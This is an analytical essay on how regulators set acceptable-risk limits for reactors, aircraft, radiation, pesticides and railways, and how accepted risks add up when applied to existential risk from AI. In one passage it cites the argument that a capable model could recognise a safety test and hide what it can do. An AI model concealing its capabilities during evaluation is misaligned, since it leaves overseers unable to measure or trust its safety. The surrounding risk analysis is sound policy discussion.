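People have to decide which dangers to take seriously even when they don't know how probable those dangers are. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher, was responding to a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. Because wrongly ignoring such a risk could mean losing everything, Price puts the heavier burden of proof on those who want to dismiss it, much as criminal courts put it on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is such a serious harm.

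The principle sets a very demanding standard if the permitted probability falls in proportion to the number of deaths. If people may ignore a one-in-a-million risk to one person, they may ignore a risk to all eight billion only if its probability is below one in eight quadrillion. Nobody can show that a new technology is that safe. Häggström notes that even crossing a street might, through some chain of accidents, start a global catastrophe, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous harms in this way. Price replies that the problem doesn't arise for AI at present, because the probabilities people give for disaster are far from tiny.

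Price also suggests a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity, roughly one in ten million. The figure comes from airlines, which make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year. This argument is weaker than the principle itself. A one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people still means 800 expected deaths, and it isn't clear what in AI development corresponds to one flight. Price also takes the figure from an accepted risk without accounting for the benefits or alternatives. Finally, a risk can be too serious to ignore and still be acceptable, since a surgeon should take a 1% chance of death seriously but may still be right to operate.

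### When consistency does have force

Defenders of precedents can reasonably reply that if every option is unique, no two decisions can ever be inconsistent, and a regulator can excuse any standard by finding some difference between the cases. Hansson calls it a "technocratic dream" to judge safety measures in every sector by the same standard, because road safety depends on town planning and workplace safety on labour law. Such dependencies explain why some standards differ, but they don't excuse every difference.

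The differences are hard to excuse when research could be misused to cause harm, because such research could affect large parts of society wherever it takes place. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* found that expert reviewers disagreed substantially about the risks of the projects in the study and how to manage them. If one institution's reviewers are strict and another's are lax, the second institution can expose the public to a danger that the first would have refused, even if their projects are alike.

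Consistency therefore has force once the relevant differences are gone. Someone who accepts X has no good reason to refuse Y if all of these conditions hold:

1. Y is no larger than X over the same period, the evidence for its size is as good, and its harm is no harder to reverse.
2. Y brings at least as much benefit.
3. Y has no better alternative.
4. The people who bear Y consent to it as much as those who bear X, and share as fairly in the benefits.

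A neighbouring town with the same floods, an equally safe dam and its own vote could cite the first town's dam and meet every condition. Even then, the comparison would not show that the first town had decided well.

If nuclear weapons are the precedent, AI's defenders have not shown that its risk is small enough to meet the conditions. Häggström puts the current risk of extinction from AI well into double-digit percentages, though others think it is much lower. He argues that the developers should have to show that the risk is small, and that their tests can't do this, partly because a sufficiently capable model could recognise a test and hide what it can do. The companies have also generally not said how much risk they would accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers mostly base their limits on a model's capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers'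 Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 4% for setting a risk tolerance, partly because it promised to bring risks to an "acceptable" level without specifying a probability or an amount of harm. Without such figures, nobody can check whether AI's risk is smaller than that of nuclear war.

AI offers much greater benefits than nuclear weapons, which may deter wars but don't cure diseases. Bostrom's calculation shows how much people now alive could gain if superintelligence did cure them. According to Häggström, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would not halt AI development for an extinction risk below 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström expects even successful AI to "wreak havoc" across the labour market, so the size of the net benefit is disputed.

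The benefit and the risk also have to belong to the same option. Häggström warns against applying Aaronson's 2% separately to each new model. If every release carried that risk, the cumulative chance of extinction would pass 50% at the 35th. A company that cites the end of ageing as the benefit of AI therefore has to count the risk of every release needed to get there. If it counts only the next model's risk, it should count only that model's benefits. This is a difficulty for the view that people accept whole options, because someone has to decide where one option ends and the next begins.

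AI and nuclear weapons are about even on consent, because the public had little say over either. Häggström wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed, and in 2025 he saw neither. He doesn't require each person's individual consent, which would give everyone a veto. Matching nuclear weapons on consent is a low standard, and AI would do worse against a precedent such as the flood dam, which the residents had voted for.

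The sharpest disagreement is over alternatives, which depend partly on who is choosing. A company may reason that if it stops, a competitor will build the same system, perhaps less carefully. If so, stopping may do little to reduce the danger. Governments acting together have more options because they can restrain all the competitors at once. Häggström wants strict regulation in the United States, followed quickly by binding international agreements. He answers the objection that China would carry on regardless by saying that its leaders are probably no keener than American leaders to destroy the world. That gives both governments a reason to agree, though each would need a way to check that the other was complying. If they could do that, AI would fail the condition on alternatives, even if no single company could do better by stopping.

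## The view that accepted risks can set a limited share for a new source

Regulators who license reactors, aircraft or pesticides can't compare every possible option each time, and designers need to know the limit before they start. As a compromise, many regulators use the risks people already live with to decide how much total risk is reasonable, then let a new source add only a small part of that. The ceiling on total risk from all sources is called a risk budget, and dividing it among the sources is called apportionment.

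Formally, this view differs little from the argument from accepted risk. The original argument requires the new risk Y to be no larger than the accepted risk X, while this version requires Y to be no larger than f × X, where f is a fraction such as one in a thousand. With a fraction that small, it would take a thousand new sources to double the total risk, so it is much more plausible that adding one is acceptable. But someone has to choose the fraction, and X may be out of date. Regulators of reactors, aircraft, radiation, pesticides and railways have written rules of roughly this kind, and most have run into both problems.

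### A thousandth of the neighbours' risk

In 1986 the NRC adopted two numerical safety goals for American nuclear plants. For people living within a mile of a plant, deaths soon after a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death they already face. For people within ten miles, the plant should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. Both goals apply to the average person in the area, who may face less risk than the closest neighbours.

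In the early 1980s accidents killed about five in every 10,000 Americans each year, so the first goal limited the yearly risk of death from reactor accidents to one in two million. Cancer killed about two in every 1,000, so the second goal was one in 500,000. Suppose 2,000 people live within a mile of a plant. Ordinary accidents would kill about one of them every year, and the first goal would allow reactor accidents to kill one more every thousand years. Together the two goals allow a quarter of the one-in-100,000 risk that the Atomic Industrial Forum had proposed in 1981, although the Forum's limit applied to every neighbour, while the NRC's goals applied only to the average one.

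These goals avoid some of the problems with Starr's curves, because nobody has to estimate the benefit of electricity in dollars. Meeting them doesn't make a plant acceptable, and operators still have to follow all the ordinary safety rules. The NRC has explained that its policy statement was not a regulation, though it influenced several regulatory decisions, including how the agency analyses proposed improvements to existing plants.

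It is hard to justify choosing 0.1% over nearby figures. The NRC wanted people near a plant to bear no significant extra risk. An extra 0.1% is surely insignificant, but so, arguably, is an extra 0.5%. Many in the industry thought 1% more appropriate and said that 0.1% would be hard to achieve. Choosing 1% would have allowed ten times as many deaths, and death statistics can't show which figure is right. Regulators in different countries have disagreed by even more. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an online compilation of official limits, lists targets for the yearly probability of a large release of radioactive material. The target is one in 100,000 in the United States and one in ten million in France and Russia. Some of that gap may come from different definitions of a large release.

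The same compilation notes that the absolute American figures are still based on death rates from the 1980s. Accidental deaths have become more common since then. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted about 227,000 deaths from unintentional injuries in 2022, or 6.8 for every 10,000 people, and nearly half were drug poisonings. If the NRC updated its baseline, it would let reactors become about a third more dangerous because more Americans now die of overdoses, which few people would see as a reason to allow it.

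The goals also leave out harms other than death, and the NRC acknowledges that they don't address environmental harm. The 2011 accident at Fukushima, Japan, forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, while radiation killed few people, if any. A plant could have a fairly high risk of an accident like that and still meet both goals.

They also do not limit the number of plants. Hardly anyone lives within ten miles of several plants, so each person's risk stays small however many the country builds, but the national total rises with each one. If 100 plants each had 100,000 people within ten miles, and each caused as many cancer deaths as its share allowed, together they would cause about 20 deaths a year. The NRC said that nuclear power should be no more dangerous to society than competing ways of making electricity, but it set no numerical ceiling for the industry as a whole.

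### One in a billion for each way an aircraft can fail

Aviation regulators divide the total much more finely. In the 1960s British officials had to decide how safe the systems of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, needed to be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for aircraft makers from the US Federal Aviation Administration, recounts how they arrived at a number:

1. Aircraft at the time had roughly one severe accident in every million hours of flight.
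2. About 10% of those accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems, so systems in a new aircraft should cause no more than one severe accident in ten million hours.
3. An aircraft was assumed to have no more than 100 ways in which its systems could fail catastrophically. Each could therefore have a hundredth of the allowance, or one in a billion hours.

In symbols, 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹. The officials added the third step because an earlier approach had proved onerous. The Concorde standard had capped the total for all catastrophic failures, so checking it meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft and adding up the results. With a separate limit for each failure, engineers can assess the hydraulics without waiting for the analysis of the electrical supply.

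This method is convenient, but the total may be wrong. *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, which contains the equivalent guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), states that its figure of 100 was chosen "arbitrarily". An aircraft with 300 possible catastrophic failures, all at the limit, would pass every individual test but have three times the total risk allowed. In practice, many failures are probably much less likely than their limits allow, which leaves some margin.

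If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours in total. Over that time, a failure at the limit of one in a billion per flight hour has about a 9% chance of ever happening. With a hundred different possible failures at that limit, engineers would expect about nine accidents, even though they wouldn't expect any particular one of the failures to occur.

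The baseline is out of date here too, this time because serious accidents have become rarer, as one would expect. The airline figures that Price used imply roughly one serious accident in 24 million hours if the average flight lasts two hours. Ten per cent of that risk, split 100 ways, would be one in 24 billion hours. The one-in-a-billion figure is about 24 times as high as the same method would produce today. The FAA has kept it anyway, explaining that the values are not goals for the accident rate and that aircraft designed with them and the accompanying rules have proved acceptably safe in service.

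Those accompanying rules provide much of the protection. They forbid designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. A manufacturer who relies on two failures being independent has to look for anything that could cause both, such as a fire, a bird strike, a burst tyre or the same mistake in maintenance. If experience shows that a catastrophic failure can happen, a calculated probability below one in a billion isn't enough to satisfy the FAA.

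Even so, a limit protects people only from failures that analysts have recognised and classified correctly. The guidance permits lower probabilities for more severe failures, with one in a billion reserved for catastrophic ones. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people after a single faulty sensor on each plane caused a flight-control program to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had classified this malfunction as less than catastrophic, partly because it expected pilots to respond correctly within seconds, so neither the one-in-a-billion limit nor the ban on catastrophic single failures applied. The FAA acknowledges in its current guidance that nobody can yet quantify the probability of crew errors. Analysts may still assume that pilots will respond properly if they can recognise the problem and the response doesn't overload them.

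Limiting risk per flight hour has an advantage over the reactor goals in that it takes some account of benefits without anyone having to price them, because the benefit of flying grows roughly with the hours flown. An airline that doubles its flights doubles its expected accidents but also carries twice as many people. However, the limit doesn't cap the total number of accidents, and if the world flew ten times as much, it would allow ten times as many.

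### One ceiling over several sources

The reactor goals and the aircraft limit both limit the risk a single source may add. Radiation regulators also limit a person's total dose from all the sources they regulate. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations most countries follow, advises that members of the public should receive no more than 1 millisievert (a unit of radiation dose) a year from these sources combined, excluding medical treatment and natural radiation. At the usual estimate of a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert, each year at the limit carries a risk of about one in 20,000.

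Each source then has its own lower limit, which regulators call a dose constraint. For radioactive waste disposal, the ICRP's 2007 recommendations set this at no more than 0.3 millisieverts a year, and British law sets the same maximum for discharges from a new source. Someone living near three such sources could receive 0.9 millisieverts a year and remain within the overall limit, but a fourth source adding the full 0.3 would put them over it. The regulator would have to tighten the constraints or refuse permission, even if the fourth source was no worse than the other three.

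Such a scheme directly addresses the premise that accepting X leaves room for Y. The golf developer's argument would fail under it, because the town's existing dam would count against a second one.

The overall limit still comes partly from accepted risk. When the ICRP adopted 1 millisievert in 1990, it considered both the risk of cancer and natural radiation. Natural sources other than radon, a gas that collects in houses, gave people about 1 millisievert a year, and at least twice that at high altitudes and in some other places. The ICRP thought these differences could hardly be called unacceptable. But most people who move to the mountains have never heard that cosmic rays give them a higher dose there, so their behaviour is no better evidence of accepted risk than Starr's accident records.

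Radiation regulators compensate for this by requiring more than compliance with a dose limit. The ICRP also asks whether a new use of radiation does more good than harm, and requires operators to keep doses as far below the limit as they reasonably can. Both requirements bring in the benefits and alternatives that a limit alone leaves out. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* gives an example from British policy on nuclear waste. The risk of serious harm from a disposal facility had to stay below one in 100,000 a year, and the operator had to keep looking for ways to reduce it until it was below one in a million.

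Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, applies a similar scheme much more widely. Haugen and Rausand's lecture slides, *Risk Assessment*, describe its three zones. Some risks are too high to allow, some are low enough to leave alone, and operators must reduce those in between as far as is reasonably practicable. The regulator calls the middle zone "tolerable", a word Fischhoff explains as covering risks that people accept for now, until they can find a better trade-off. On that understanding, an accepted risk gives nobody a permanent right to impose the same amount again.

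American pesticide law goes further in requiring regulators to count existing uses. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to assess different routes of exposure separately, so residues in food might pass one test and household sprays another. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 required it to add these exposures together. Before allowing residues of a pesticide on food, the agency must be reasonably certain that total exposure through food, drinking water and use around the home will do no harm. It must also consider other chemicals that harm the body in the same way.

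Officials described the new system as a "risk cup". The size of the cup is the amount of a chemical that a person could take in every day without expected harm, and each use fills part of it. If animals show no ill effects at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, regulators commonly divide by ten because people may be more sensitive than animals, and by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others, which leaves 0.1 milligrams. The 1996 law adds another factor of ten to protect children unless reliable data justify a different one, which reduces the cup to 0.01 milligrams. If uses on apples, wheat and lawns already fill 90% of the cup, the manufacturer can't add a use on grapes that needs 15%. It must give up another use or show that people are exposed to less than the agency thought.

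This is the clearest reversal of the argument from accepted risk. The grape grower may point out that the EPA allows much larger residues on apples, but those residues are why the cup has no room for the grapes. The cup's size comes from toxicology, so it also doesn't depend on whether society was right to tolerate older dangers. The factors of ten are still conventions, and a factor of eight would have been just as easy to defend.

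The risk cup doesn't determine which uses should get the room in it. A use approved in 1970 has no better claim to that room than one proposed today, except that farmers already depend on the older use. Manufacturers often decide which uses to give up, and they have an interest in keeping the profitable ones, which may not be the most valuable to society.

In the long fight over the insecticide chlorpyrifos, people could agree that total exposure was too high and still disagree about which uses to end. In 2020 the EPA identified 11 crops on which farmers might safely keep using it if most other food uses ended. In 2021 the agency banned the chemical on all food after concluding that total exposure was too high. A federal appeals court threw out the ban in 2023 because the agency had not properly considered allowing continued use on the 11 crops.

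The EPA adds up exposures to chemicals that act on the body in the same way, but each such group has its own risk cup, and an ordinary diet contains residues from several unrelated groups. The law sets no limit on the combined harm from all pesticides, or from pesticides, radiation and traffic together. A risk budget covers only the sources that someone has decided to count, and regulators tend to count the ones their own agency controls.

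### Replacing an old danger or adding to it

European railway engineers have used two rules that start from accepted risk and can give opposite answers. One compares a new system with the system it resembles, and the other limits how much the new system may add to a person's chance of dying.

The French government's *Décret n° 2017-440 du 30 mars 2017* (2017) requires new metros, trams and other guided public transport systems to provide an overall level of safety at least equal to the existing level, or to that of comparable systems, for passengers, staff and everyone else. Engineers call this principle GAME, from the French for "globally at least equivalent". An independent body must check that the design meets it.

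Taken alone, this would be very close to the argument from accepted risk with the fraction f set at one. But a new metro often replaces an old one or takes passengers from it. If the old line closes, the town swaps one risk for another that is no larger, so the total doesn't grow. The objection that society would have to carry both X and Y then doesn't apply, though it does if the town keeps the old line alongside the new one.

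The French rules also address ageing baselines. A 2003 decree, reproduced in a guide from STRMTG, the state agency for the safety of ski lifts and guided transport, required only that new systems match existing ones. The 2017 version requires designers to take account of developments in good engineering practice and of experience with comparable systems. A company can no longer defend a new metro by pointing to one from the 1970s that lacks now-standard equipment. The required level of safety therefore rises as engineers learn, without anyone setting a new number. How much it rises is a matter of judgement, on which the company and the assessor may disagree.

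A baseline can also be wrong from the start. The European Union requires railways to assess the risk of any significant change, which they may do by following codes of practice, comparing the new system with a similar one, or estimating the risk explicitly. Van Veen (2014) notes in *Is it safe enough* that this method assumes the current situation is safe. The European Commission took a similar approach when it introduced common safety targets, which it wanted to base on countries' existing targets and performance so that safety would not fall in any of them. Preventing a decline doesn't show that a country with dangerous railways should have had safer ones, and it may hold a country with very safe railways to a standard that costs more than it is worth.

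The French principle's use of "globally" creates another difficulty. Haugen and Rausand point out that the principle applies to the overall level of risk, regardless of how particular risks are distributed. A driverless metro might save five passengers but kill three more maintenance workers over the same period. It would be safer overall, but the workers would have good reason to object.

The second rule, which engineers have applied in Germany, is called minimum endogenous mortality. As Haugen and Rausand explain it, the rule counts deaths connected with technology and human activities, such as work, transport, machines and sport, although its name suggests deaths from natural causes. In developed countries this risk is lowest for children between five and 15, and the rule puts it at two in 10,000 a year. A new transport system may add at most one in 100,000 a year, which is 5% of that.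 Everyone else already faces a higher risk, so the same addition is a smaller share of theirs.

Basing the rule on the safest age group makes it stricter than basing it on the average person, and protects the people who had the least say. But the baseline is old. In Germany, only about one in 10,000 children of that age now dies each year from any cause, including disease. The rate from technology and activities alone must be lower, so the permitted one in 100,000 is at least 10% of the real minimum and probably much more.

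The two railway rules conflict whenever the existing system is unusually safe or dangerous. Suppose a regular passenger on an old line has a one-in-a-million chance each year of being killed by it, and the proposed replacement has a risk of eight in a million. The German rule allows the replacement, because eight in a million is below one in 100,000. The French rule doesn't, because the replacement is eight times as dangerous. Now suppose the old line's risk is three in 100,000 and the new one's is two in 100,000. The French rule allows the change, and the German rule forbids it even though it would save lives. The French rule is plainly better in this case, at least if the alternative is to keep running the old trains.

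The German cap is also 20 times looser than the NRC's goal for reactor accidents. There may be good reasons for the difference. The people most exposed to a tram's risks are mostly its passengers, who choose to ride and benefit from the trip, while a reactor's neighbours bear more of its risk but get the same electricity as people 100 miles away. But neither number comes with such an explanation, so a third regulator who wanted to borrow one would have to guess which differences mattered. Fischhoff thought it would have been "a serious indictment" of American regulation if agencies had made the same demands of very different technologies. On that view, it is good for the numbers to differ somewhat, provided that somebody can explain why.

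STRMTG's *Guide d’application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025) explains how to apply France's GAME principle to automated road transport, for passengers and for goods. Designers can compare a new tram with older trams, but for a driverless shuttle they have to use another kind of vehicle as the baseline. Choosing human-driven buses rather than private cars could make a large difference to the result.

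### Many deaths in one event

Most of these rules limit the risk to one person, so they barely account for how many people an accident could kill. Suppose a disaster that would kill everyone within its reach has a one in two million chance of happening each year, which is the NRC's figure. If it reaches 2,000 people, the expected loss is one life in a thousand years. If it reaches all eight billion, the expected loss is 4,000 lives a year, and the disaster would also end humanity. Each person within reach faces the same risk in both cases, so a limit on individual risk would allow both or forbid both. The aircraft rules do grade failures by severity, but their most severe category is the loss of an aircraft.

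Some regulators limit large accidents separately. According to Haugen and Rausand, the Health and Safety Executive regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 a year. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* lists American guidelines for dams that base the permitted probability of failure on the number of people it would kill. It also lists US limits for commercial space launches, which cap the risk per launch at one in a million for the most endangered member of the public and one in 10,000 for the public as a whole. If the second cap counts expected casualties, a launch that could injure or kill a million people would need a probability of disaster below one in ten billion, whereas the individual cap alone would allow one in a million. But these limits apply to each launch, so a company that launches twice as often is allowed twice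 the total risk.

Nobody wrote these rules for human extinction, and extending them to it gives very different limits. The British limit for 50 deaths amounts to one expected death in a hundred years. If the permitted probability falls in proportion to the number killed, the limit for eight billion deaths is about one in 800 billion a year. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which examines the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, starts instead from the British policy on nuclear waste. Under that policy, a risk of killing about five people was unacceptable if its probability exceeded one in a million a year. Scaling that limit to the whole world population gives about one in a quadrillion a year, and the paper argues that the limit should be far lower because a global catastrophe calls for extra risk aversion.

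Both results come from British safety policy, but they differ by a factor of about a thousand, even before counting that extra aversion. Part of the gap is there because one figure marks the point where a risk becomes intolerable and the other marks the point where operators may stop trying to reduce it. The rest is there because regulators set each limit for its own kind of accident and had no reason to make the limits agree about a disaster a hundred million times larger.

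Scaled limits also fail to count the risk an activity removes, as did the benchmark that ruled out the only treatment for a deadly disease. Suppose astronomers found an asteroid with a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the Earth and killing everyone, and a mission to deflect it would remove that danger but have a one-in-a-billion chance of causing the same disaster by mistake. The mission would cut the total risk almost a thousandfold, but a limit of one in 800 billion on the risk any new activity may add would forbid it.

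As with the limit that followed from Price's principle, nobody could show that a new technology met this one. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure is too small to confirm by watching a technology work. Aircraft designers estimate chances that small by combining the failure rates of parts they can test, and the FAA generally also requires engineering judgement and compliance with rules such as the ban on catastrophic single failures. The designers also start with a list of the ways an aircraft can fail, compiled over decades of accidents. Anyone setting a risk budget for advanced AI would need a comparable list before dividing the budget by 100.

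## Whether accepting one risk leaves room for another

Regulators who use a risk budget, such as the pesticide risk cup or the ceiling on radiation doses, add up the existing risks before they allow a new one. Nobody keeps such a budget for human extinction, so someone who proposes a new extinction risk can compare it with a single existing danger without ever working out the total.

The total is easy to calculate when two dangers are independent, meaning that neither makes the other more or less likely. Suppose that over some period an existing danger has probability p of causing a catastrophe, and a new one has probability q. People escape both with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

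1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p + q − pq.

When two risks are small, the chance of both striking, pq, is tiny, so the total risk is close to their sum. A danger with a 0.1% chance of striking each year has a 9.5% chance of striking within a century. Adding a second danger just like it raises the chance that at least one strikes to 18.1%. Accepting a second danger because it is no larger than the first therefore nearly doubles the risk.

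People can also use the same precedent repeatedly. If a society accepts ten risks of 1% in succession, each because it is no larger than the last, the combined risk is 9.6%. If the precedent is instead the total risk accepted so far, the total grows faster, and "no larger than what we already accept" never sets a limit. Accepting a 1% risk then justifies accepting another 1%, and the new total of nearly 2% justifies nearly 2% more. The total roughly doubles each time at first, reaching 47% after six steps and 72% after seven.

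In their 1980 guide, Fischhoff and colleagues raised this problem for standards based on natural background levels, such as those of radiation. Such a standard doesn't specify when exposures that are tolerable on their own become intolerable together. Suppose a regulator lets any plant add a tenth of the natural dose. One plant looks harmless by comparison, but ten plants double the dose of anyone exposed to them all. The natural dose is the same however many plants there are, so measuring it more accurately wouldn't help the regulator decide how many to allow.

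### Why a dangerous world is no excuse

Under this formula, a new risk q raises the total by q(1 − p), where p is the existing risk. This increase is less than q, and the difference grows with p. If the existing risk is 1%, a new risk of 1% adds 0.99 percentage points. If the existing risk is 50%, the same new risk adds only 0.5 percentage points. Taken at face value, this would have the odd consequence of making a dangerous new technology easier to defend in a world where catastrophe was already likely.

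The new risk adds less because the old danger kills everyone anyway in half of the possible futures, which is no merit of the new technology. In the other half, people face the same 1% chance of dying from it as they would in a safer world. Their overall chance of survival falls from 50% to 49.5%, the same proportional loss as a fall from 99% to about 98%. Similarly, a victim's even chance of dying of something else would not justify halving a poisoner's sentence.

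The philosopher Toby Ord discusses such effects in an appendix to *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, and notes that they make little difference while all the risks are close to zero. They matter a great deal when one risk is very large. If two independent risks are 90% and 10%, the total is 91%. Removing the smaller risk lowers the total to 90%, while removing the larger one lowers it to 10%. This is a reason to work on the larger risk first, rather than an excuse for adding a smaller one.

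Ord estimated the total risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, according to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. He put the risk from AI at about one in ten, higher than for any other danger. If AI's risk is independent of the rest, the other dangers together carry a risk of about 7.4%, and AI raises the total by about 9.3 percentage points.

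Adding the risks up assumes that they are equally severe. The entry *Total existential risk* explains that Ord's comparison treats existential catastrophes as differing only in probability, which is usually reasonable because each would destroy nearly all of humanity's future. It wouldn't be reasonable to combine the probabilities of extinction and a recoverable disaster into one number. The estimates are also rough. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that their purpose is "to show the right order of magnitude", so no conclusion should depend on the difference between 9.3 and 10.

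### Risks that share a cause

Dangers are often not independent. The general formula subtracts the chance that both catastrophes happen:

total = p + q − P(both).

For two catastrophes with a 1% chance each, the chance of at least one is 2% if they can't both happen, 1.99% if they are independent, and 1% if they only ever happen together. So a shared cause can make the total smaller, as long as each individual risk stays the same. Adding up published estimates can therefore overstate the total. If one expert's figure for AI and another's for pandemics both include an engineered virus that an AI system helped to design, the sum counts that danger twice.

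But the existing risk, p, may change when AI arrives. Bostrom thinks that systems approaching human-level general ability could make the world more dangerous even before anyone fully deploys a more advanced one. They might spread the ability to make new bioweapons, control vast swarms of drones, or raise the geopolitical stakes enough to start a major war. Suppose the existing risk is 1% and a new AI system has a 1% chance of killing everyone directly. If the system also raises the existing risk to 2%, the total becomes 2.98%. The system has added almost two percentage points, though its developer could truthfully describe its direct risk as 1%.

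Ord calls something a risk factor if it raises the chance of existential catastrophe without necessarily being one itself. A war between great powers is a leading example, since it could push governments to build more dangerous weapons and stop them cooperating against pandemics. A race to build AI could have similar effects. An estimate that just adds the risk from AI to those from war and disease will leave out these effects, unless someone re-estimates the risks from war and disease on the assumption that the race goes ahead.

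Shared causes are also more worrying when a society could recover from either disaster alone but might not survive both together. If a severe war and a severe pandemic each have a 1% chance and are independent, the chance of both is one in 10,000. If they always occur together, it is one in 100. The chance of at least one disaster is then nearly halved, but the chance of both is a hundred times higher.

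### When AI would lower the total

AI might reduce the other dangers, which gives its advocates a much better answer to additivity than the argument from accepted risk does. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests that safe and powerful AI could automate many of the measures that prevent other catastrophes. Bostrom adds that an aligned superintelligence could help countries avoid war and counter new bioweapons. If AI removed more risk than it added, refusing it would be the more dangerous choice.

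How much is enough? Suppose AI has probability q of causing a catastrophe itself, and cuts the existing risk from p to p′. The total with AI is 1 − (1 − p′)(1 − q), and this is below p only when

q < (p − p′) / (1 − p′).

If AI cuts the other risks from 10% to 6%, its own risk has to be below 4.3% for the total risk to fall. If AI cuts them only to 9%, the limit is 1.1%, and if it removes them altogether, the limit is 10%. If AI makes the other risks worse, the total risk rises however small AI's own risk is.

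If AI's risk, q, equals all the existing risks combined, p, the two sides of the formula balance only when p′ is zero. AI would then have to eliminate every other risk just to keep the total the same. Yet by the argument from accepted risk, AI would be acceptable without any reduction in the other risks, because the new risk is no larger than the old one.

Ord's figures make the condition hard to meet within this century. If the other dangers total 7.4%, AI's own risk would have to be below 7.4% even if AI eliminated all of them on its first day. Ord's estimate for AI is higher, but the numbers are too rough for the difference to settle the matter. If AI's risk were 25%, the defence would clearly fail for this century.

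Protection from natural hazards could offset little of the risk from AI. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) explains why Ord thinks natural extinction risk must be far below 1% a century. Humans have survived about 2,000 centuries, and the chance of that would be about two in a billion if the risk were 1% in each. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that puts the natural risk below one in 870,000 a year. At that rate, it would take about 92,000 years to accumulate a 10% risk, so deflecting asteroids can't justify a 10% risk from AI on any ordinary timescale. The reduction would have to come from dangers that people create, such as war and engineered disease, which AI might instead increase.

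### Whether repeated risks end in extinction

*On extinction risk over time and AI*, a LessWrong post about a reader who can be talked into one extinction risk after another, argues that repeatedly accepting such risks leads to extinction "with near certainty". It says that promising to stop later would not solve this, because someone can always argue for moving the line again. The post concludes that people have to draw the line now.

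In *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a gambler who wins 75% of double-or-nothing bets. Betting everything each time gives the highest average winnings, but after five bets the gambler has a 76% chance of having lost it all. Alexander thinks most technologies are good bets because society can recover from the ones that go wrong. But developing a technology that could destroy the world means betting everything, and ten such bets at even odds would leave a 1 in 1,024 chance of survival.

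If each risk carries the same chance of extinction, accepting one after another eventually makes extinction nearly certain, just as a constant yearly risk of war eventually makes war nearly certain. At 1% each, the cumulative chance of extinction passes 50% at the 69th risk and 99% at the 459th.

The claim fails if the risks shrink fast enough. Suppose the first risk is 1% and each later risk is half the one before. The total never reaches 2%, however many risks follow. More generally, Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that when a danger varies over time, survival is possible only if the yearly risks over the whole future add up to a finite number.

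Extinction can be certain in the end even if each risk is smaller than the last. This happens if the risks are 1%, half of 1%, a third of 1% and so on, because their sum grows without limit. But it would take more than 10²⁹ of these risks for the chance of extinction to pass 50%. Eventual certainty can therefore mean very little in practice, and anyone who relies on it should say how soon the danger would become serious.

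The post's argument against drawing the line later is weaker than its arithmetic. The argument assumes that whatever made the first risk reasonable will make the next one reasonable too. But suppose a society set a risk budget, deciding never to accept more than 2% in total, and had already accepted 1%. It would have reason to refuse a second risk of 1.5%, even one with the same benefits as the first, so it would have a line above zero. The worry that people would raise the budget whenever a tempting project exceeded it is reasonable, but they could abandon a ban in the same way.

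Refusing new technology still leaves the world with repeated risks from existing dangers. If nuclear weapons carry a yearly risk that never changes, a nuclear catastrophe is as certain in the long run as a catastrophe from repeated gambles on AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to the technology of 1924. The yearly risk might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the dangers of the following century again. In a 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that once a risky technology exists, the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically positive and may be high.

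Building AI faster is not necessarily safer. The 2024 version at first assumes that all technologies, including protective ones, speed up together. It also gives an example where dangerous technology speeds up but safety measures stay on their old schedule, and the chance of long-term survival drops to zero. Going faster can reduce "state" risks, which build up over time. But if each experiment carries its own risk, like a pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, doing the same experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, and only skipping some of them lowers it.

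### One risk to end the rest

A commenter on the LessWrong post thinks that success with AI would not be "just another draw out of the extinction urn", because it could bring lasting safety, with no future draws. This is a serious reply to the claim about repeated risks. Suppose the dangers other than AI carry a 7.4% risk every century, as in the calculation from Ord's figures. Over ten centuries, the cumulative risk is 54%. If AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone but otherwise ended all the other dangers for good, it would raise the risk in the first century but lower the cumulative risk from the second century onwards.

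The case for accepting one risk depends on whether the safety that follows would be permanent. Many writers hope that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", a short period of high risk followed by lasting safety. *Summary high risk low reward* describes three arguments for this hope that the philosopher David Thorstad examines and finds unconvincing. One is that human wisdom will catch up with human power, a claim Thorstad thinks nobody has stated precisely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic argument instead. As people grow richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they become willing to spend more on safety. Risk could then rise and later fall, but only if governments act on this preference. This also gives no special reason to take a large risk on AI first.

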